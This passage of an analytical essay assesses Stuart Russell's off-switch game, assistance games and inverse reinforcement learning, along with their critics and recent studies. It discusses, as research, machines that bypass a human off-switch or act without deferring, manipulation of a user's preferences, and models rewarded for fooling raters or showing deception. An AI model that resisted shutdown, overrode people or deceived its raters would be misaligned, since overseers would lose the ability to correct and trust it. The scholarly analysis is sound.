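Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to someone whose answers are unreliable, provided the probabilities Rob started with are sensible. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to get a reward function exactly right, and he sees no reason to think the starting probabilities will be any easier to get right. He applies this to another of Russell's examples, a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky orange forever. A machine confident enough in the plan, and doubtful enough about people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

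Neth also questions whether machines will always value learning. The mathematics relies on the result that free information never makes a decision worse on average, which holds for agents that maximize expected value and are certain that they will update their probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because it could be misleading. Updating correctly also takes too much computation in general, so real machines will have to approximate it. A referee suggested not building risk-averse machines, but Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want machines that are too. He adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected value, so we can infer little from the theorem about how those models will respond to shutdown.

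Neth grants that a machine might defer almost all the time. That would be enough to justify Jackson's "likely" but not "provably beneficial", and a single failure to defer could be irreversible.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

The objections so far involve a mistake by the person or the machine, or a machine that reasons differently from the one in the theorem. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove all of these and still find a machine that should sometimes bypass the switch. Russell is again a co-author. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

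| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. She should stop it on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the waiting that the code is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 7/4, which is higher than under any other arrangement.

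Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always waiting if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show that a machine with this much knowledge might still be safe. They list four conditions under which a machine in an assistance game never stays on when an attentive person would want it off. For instance, the machine must be able to observe everything the person observes, and she must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown.

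Between these extremes, giving the person more information doesn't reliably make the assistant more willing to wait for her decision. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The extra information lets the pair avoid the one really harmful case and run the code in all the others, but only if the assistant stops waiting in some of them.

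In these examples, bypassing the switch benefits the person, which makes them an odd warning. Garber and colleagues reply that the score in a real machine may not capture everything she cares about, in which case a machine that raises the score by avoiding shutdown is a problem. They also say they don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples. Their model has only one round, and asking the person carries no penalty.

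Jackson also demands that machines show people what is going on inside them. If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could go back to always waiting. But in some games that Garber and colleagues construct, the assistant can send only a few different messages, and adding one more makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

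## Whether a machine can learn what people want by watching them

The off-switch game assumes that a machine can learn something about what a person wants from her decisions. Russell's method for doing this is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that scores well.

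### One push on the cup

To learn what a person wants by watching them, a robot needs a list of candidate reward functions, a starting probability for each, and a model of the person that gives the probability of each action if a given candidate is right. After each action the person takes, the robot raises the probability of the candidates that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

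Take the coffee cup from Jackson's videos. Suppose the robot gives even odds that Ellis wants the cup low. According to its model of him, he will push the arm down with probability 0.9 if he does, and with probability 0.2 if he doesn't, because people sometimes bump into things. He pushes. The probability that he wants the cup low is now

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82 percent.

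What the robot learns from a push depends on its model of the person. In a cramped kitchen, where accidental pushes are common, the second number might be 0.6. The same push then raises the probability only to 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60 percent.

A wrong model of someone's behavior can do lasting damage. Suppose Ellis doesn't care about the cup's height and bumps the arm on six deliveries out of ten, while the robot's model assumes a probability of 0.2 for accidental pushes. Each push multiplies the odds that he wants the cup low by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and each delivery without a push divides them by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). Over ten typical deliveries the odds roughly double, so the longer the robot watches, the more confident it becomes that he wants the cup low, which is false. Russell told Yudkowsky that a machine could settle on badly wrong preferences only if it had ruled out the real ones from the start.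 This robot gave Ellis's real preference a probability of one half, but its model ruled out the real rate at which he bumps the arm by accident, so Russell's condition has to cover people's behavior as well as their preferences.

In simulations for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot did best when it expected the person it watched to be fairly rational but not perfectly so. If it expected random behavior, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, it could not tell apart the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

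### A person who teaches

Inverse reinforcement learning normally treats the person as if she were acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize her reward instead. The harder problem is that doing a job efficiently is a poor way to teach it. Someone training a beginner to make coffee would show them where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

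Their solution is the assistance game. The person's reward function is drawn at random from a known range, and only she knows what it is. On each turn, the person and the robot see the state of the world, choose actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward, calculated with her function. Because they share the reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a bonus for either. The robot may also benefit from asking a question or waiting for her next move, if the information is worth the delay.

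One of the paper's examples shows how a person can benefit from teaching a robot what she wants. She makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples and assumes she is acting alone, it infers only that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

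The calculation works because she knows how the robot will interpret her choice. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' best solutions, both players agree on their strategies beforehand, which the researchers admit is infeasible with real people. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related game in which the person uses her actions purely as signals. The pair can then learn as well as possible, but if the robot decodes the signals by a different rule from hers, the result can be arbitrarily bad. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games, which also works without assuming that the person is perfectly rational.

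### Where Jackson draws the line

Jackson doesn't mention assistance games in her Skeptic excerpt, although her description of the person as "a teacher and a teammate" suits them well. She does mention inverse reinforcement learning, as part of the old approach that Russell wants to replace. In her account, a robot trained this way infers its objective from demonstrations, and "once it is deployed, it will remain undeterred from its objective".

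Jackson has good reason to draw a contrast, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw one too. They also analyze a game in which the robot first learns and is then deployed to work alone. Once deployed, its best policy is to act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, much as Jackson describes.

But that game is itself an assistance game. The robot stops responding to people because it stops getting evidence, whichever method it used to learn. Some early versions of inverse reinforcement learning did settle on a single reward function, but others assign a probability to every candidate and can keep revising those probabilities. The robot Jackson admires in the second video infers what Ellis wants from his pushes, so it is doing a form of inverse reinforcement learning as it works. Her division also hides the fact that Russell's program grew out of the method she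 places on the old side.

### Preferences or mistakes?

The robot in the cup example needed a model of the person, the numbers 0.9 and 0.2, before it could learn anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching can supply such a model. They divide behavior into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes.

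Suppose the robot knows what Ellis would do in every situation. He may want the cup low and be good at getting what he wants. He may want it high but perversely always do the opposite of what would help. Or he may want nothing and push out of habit. Each explanation predicts the same behavior, so the robot can't tell which is true by watching him. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is also behavior, and the perverse Ellis would give the wrong one.

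Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the program, so the perverse Ellis is about as simple as the real one. A realistic account of his particular biases takes a longer program than a crude account in which everything he does is exactly what he wants. A robot that acts on the wrong explanation could do nearly as badly as possible.

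They conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about when people are being rational, which observation alone can't provide. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wants machines to use what scientists have learned about how people think and where they go wrong. This is a good answer to the perverse Ellis, whom nobody would take seriously. It works less well for a smoker who keeps buying cigarettes, because people disagree about whether he wants to smoke or is failing to quit, and a machine that helps him has to assume one or the other. Any proof that an AI is beneficial will therefore rest partly on assumptions about human error that no behavioral data can confirm.

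Jackson doesn't raise this problem in the Skeptic excerpt, where she treats a push simply as a hint of a better direction. She comes closest when she quotes Laura Blumenschein, co-creator of the inflatable bands, on the "combined uncertainty" of robots and the people working with them.

### Preferences that change or conflict

Jackson raises the problem of changing preferences when she writes of people's "complex, shifting goals". In the original assistance game, though, the person's reward function stays the same.

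*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a game in which the person's preference may change every round and the assistant sees her action but not her preference. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. One rule sets how the person acts on each preference, and the other sets how the assistant responds to each action. They prove that a pair using their methods will, in the long run, get on average at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed rules would earn. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in the theory of computation is false.

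This is progress toward proofs about learning, but the guarantee holds only if people follow a learning algorithm of their own and their preferences change only on a schedule fixed before the game begins. The researchers prove that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Russell's example of social media is such a case, because the software's choices change what users want.

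The older game excludes such manipulation by assumption, because nothing the robot does can change the person's reward function. If preferences can change, a machine might serve its owner weak coffee until she comes to like it. Whether the machine has helped her depends on whether her old or new taste counts, which her behavior before and after the change can't determine.

Conflicts between people raise a different difficulty. The basic assistance game has only one person, but Russell's first principle concerns everybody, and in *Human Compatible* he leans toward adding up people's preferences with equal weight for each person. To do this, a machine has to compare how strong those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann note that doubling all the scores in a person's reward function doesn't change what she would do. This doesn't matter with one person, but if Ellis pushes the cup down and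 his roommate pushes it up, their pushes alone don't give the machine a common scale for comparing how much each of them cares.

Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Russell proposed that a machine lacking information should put humanity's interests before its user's. The machine would still have to work out what humanity's interests are. Jackson quotes Russell on the "aggregate quality of human experience", yet her scenes pair one robot with one person, or with a person whose wishes the robot already shares. The police robot is an exception, because the man it suspects surely has preferences too, but she uses that example only to discuss the robot's confidence.

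### Too many parts to get right

Alex Turner, who spent two summers at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, admired *Human Compatible* but doubted the design. He thought it silly to reject a research program just because it had unsolved problems, but he worried about how many parts had to be nearly right at once: the model of people's mistakes, the model of their beliefs, and the machine's way of identifying the person whose preferences it should learn. Designers would have to specify how to find that person in the machine's model of the world before the machine had formed that model. If they got this wrong, the machine might learn the "preferences" of something that is not a person.

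Turner preferred a machine that predicts how highly someone would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He expected errors in such predictions to be less dangerous than errors in a reward function that a machine pursues with all its ability. But this machine also has to identify the right person and predict her considered judgment, so it avoids fewer difficulties than it first seems to.

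He later withdrew one premise of his criticism, that a reward function specifies a machine's goal. He now holds that rewards in training reshape a system's behavior piece by piece, and that the finished system need not pursue them. If so, designers can't make a machine uncertain about its aims just by writing uncertainty into its training objective, and would have to check what the trained system does.

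### A house in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only toy assistance games, most with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell and Dragan co-authored, introduces one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a world based on the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose one for each block incorrectly placed or broken.

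With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its moves early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts the person's next move. The program then simulates different sequences of moves and chooses one that does well across the houses the person might want, so it keeps track of its uncertainty about the goal while it builds.

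To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated person. Models that chose nearly perfect moves built much faster than real people and predicted people's moves poorly. The best assistants came from training with models that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play. With one of these simulated builders, the assistant cut the builder's moves from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. With a second assistant, trained to copy an expert human helper, the builder still made 241 moves.

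Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke a block because the walls were too high, AssistanceZero could work out the right height and remove the other blocks above it.

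This is much stronger evidence than the coffee-cup study that uncertainty about aims can make a machine useful in a complicated task. But it also gave people a goal instead of letting them discover or change their own, and it didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The comparison with today's language models is also indirect, because the copying assistant went through only the first stages of their usual training.

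### Have "dozens of top laboratories" changed course?

In December 2023, Jackson wrote in Nautilus that "dozens of top laboratories" were radically redesigning AI to be unsure of its aims. In the Skeptic excerpt, she writes that dozens of laboratories were working on AI that can express uncertainty in a way people understand. The second claim is easier to believe, since such work includes medical systems that report doubt about a diagnosis. She doesn't list the laboratories in either text, and the scientists she names in the excerpt work at universities and research institutes. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues still called assistance games a "poorly studied" way to train AI assistants.

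Companies train their leading language models differently. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Companies have since added a great deal of training on problems whose answers a program can check. Laidlaw and colleagues object that training for highly rated single answers discourages a model from asking what the user meant and rewards it for fooling the raters. No leading laboratory has publicly described a main model that keeps explicit probabilities for what people want. If "top laboratories" means the companies building the most capable AI, Jackson's claim was wrong in 2023, and no public evidence shows that it has come true since.

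A language model can ask a question or accept a correction without storing any such probabilities. But *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes this ability as underdeveloped in systems that act for users, partly because their training data favors fluent questions over informative ones.

Researchers have begun to add the missing uncertainty from outside the language model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game. The program has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after receiving them. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth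 the user's trouble.

In simulated cooking tasks, the program satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as the program. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification once researchers raised the models' reasoning effort above a low setting. The models apparently used the extra effort to compose an answer, not to check their interpretation of the request.

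Other language models played the users in these tests, and the program relied on a language model to estimate how well an action would serve them. It also asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. Asking less is sensible for a factual question but could be disastrous for an action nobody can undo, unless the designers have specified how much such a mistake would matter.

Russell's colleague Dragan told Jackson that uncertainty is the "key foundation upon which alignment can rest", but she also co-authored a method that doesn't infer what a person wants. Instead of learning a reward function, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes they want, whatever those are. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time,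 and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions.

Russell has become warier of the word "alignment". In October 2026, he spoke to The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, about OpenAI's decision to scrap a planned model whose test results showed deception. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term in 2014 because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, a goal he called unattainable. A month later, in the interview that Daily Baltic reported, he was still urging developers to build systems that remain uncertain about their goals. Jackson had described dozens of laboratories doing so nearly three years earlier.
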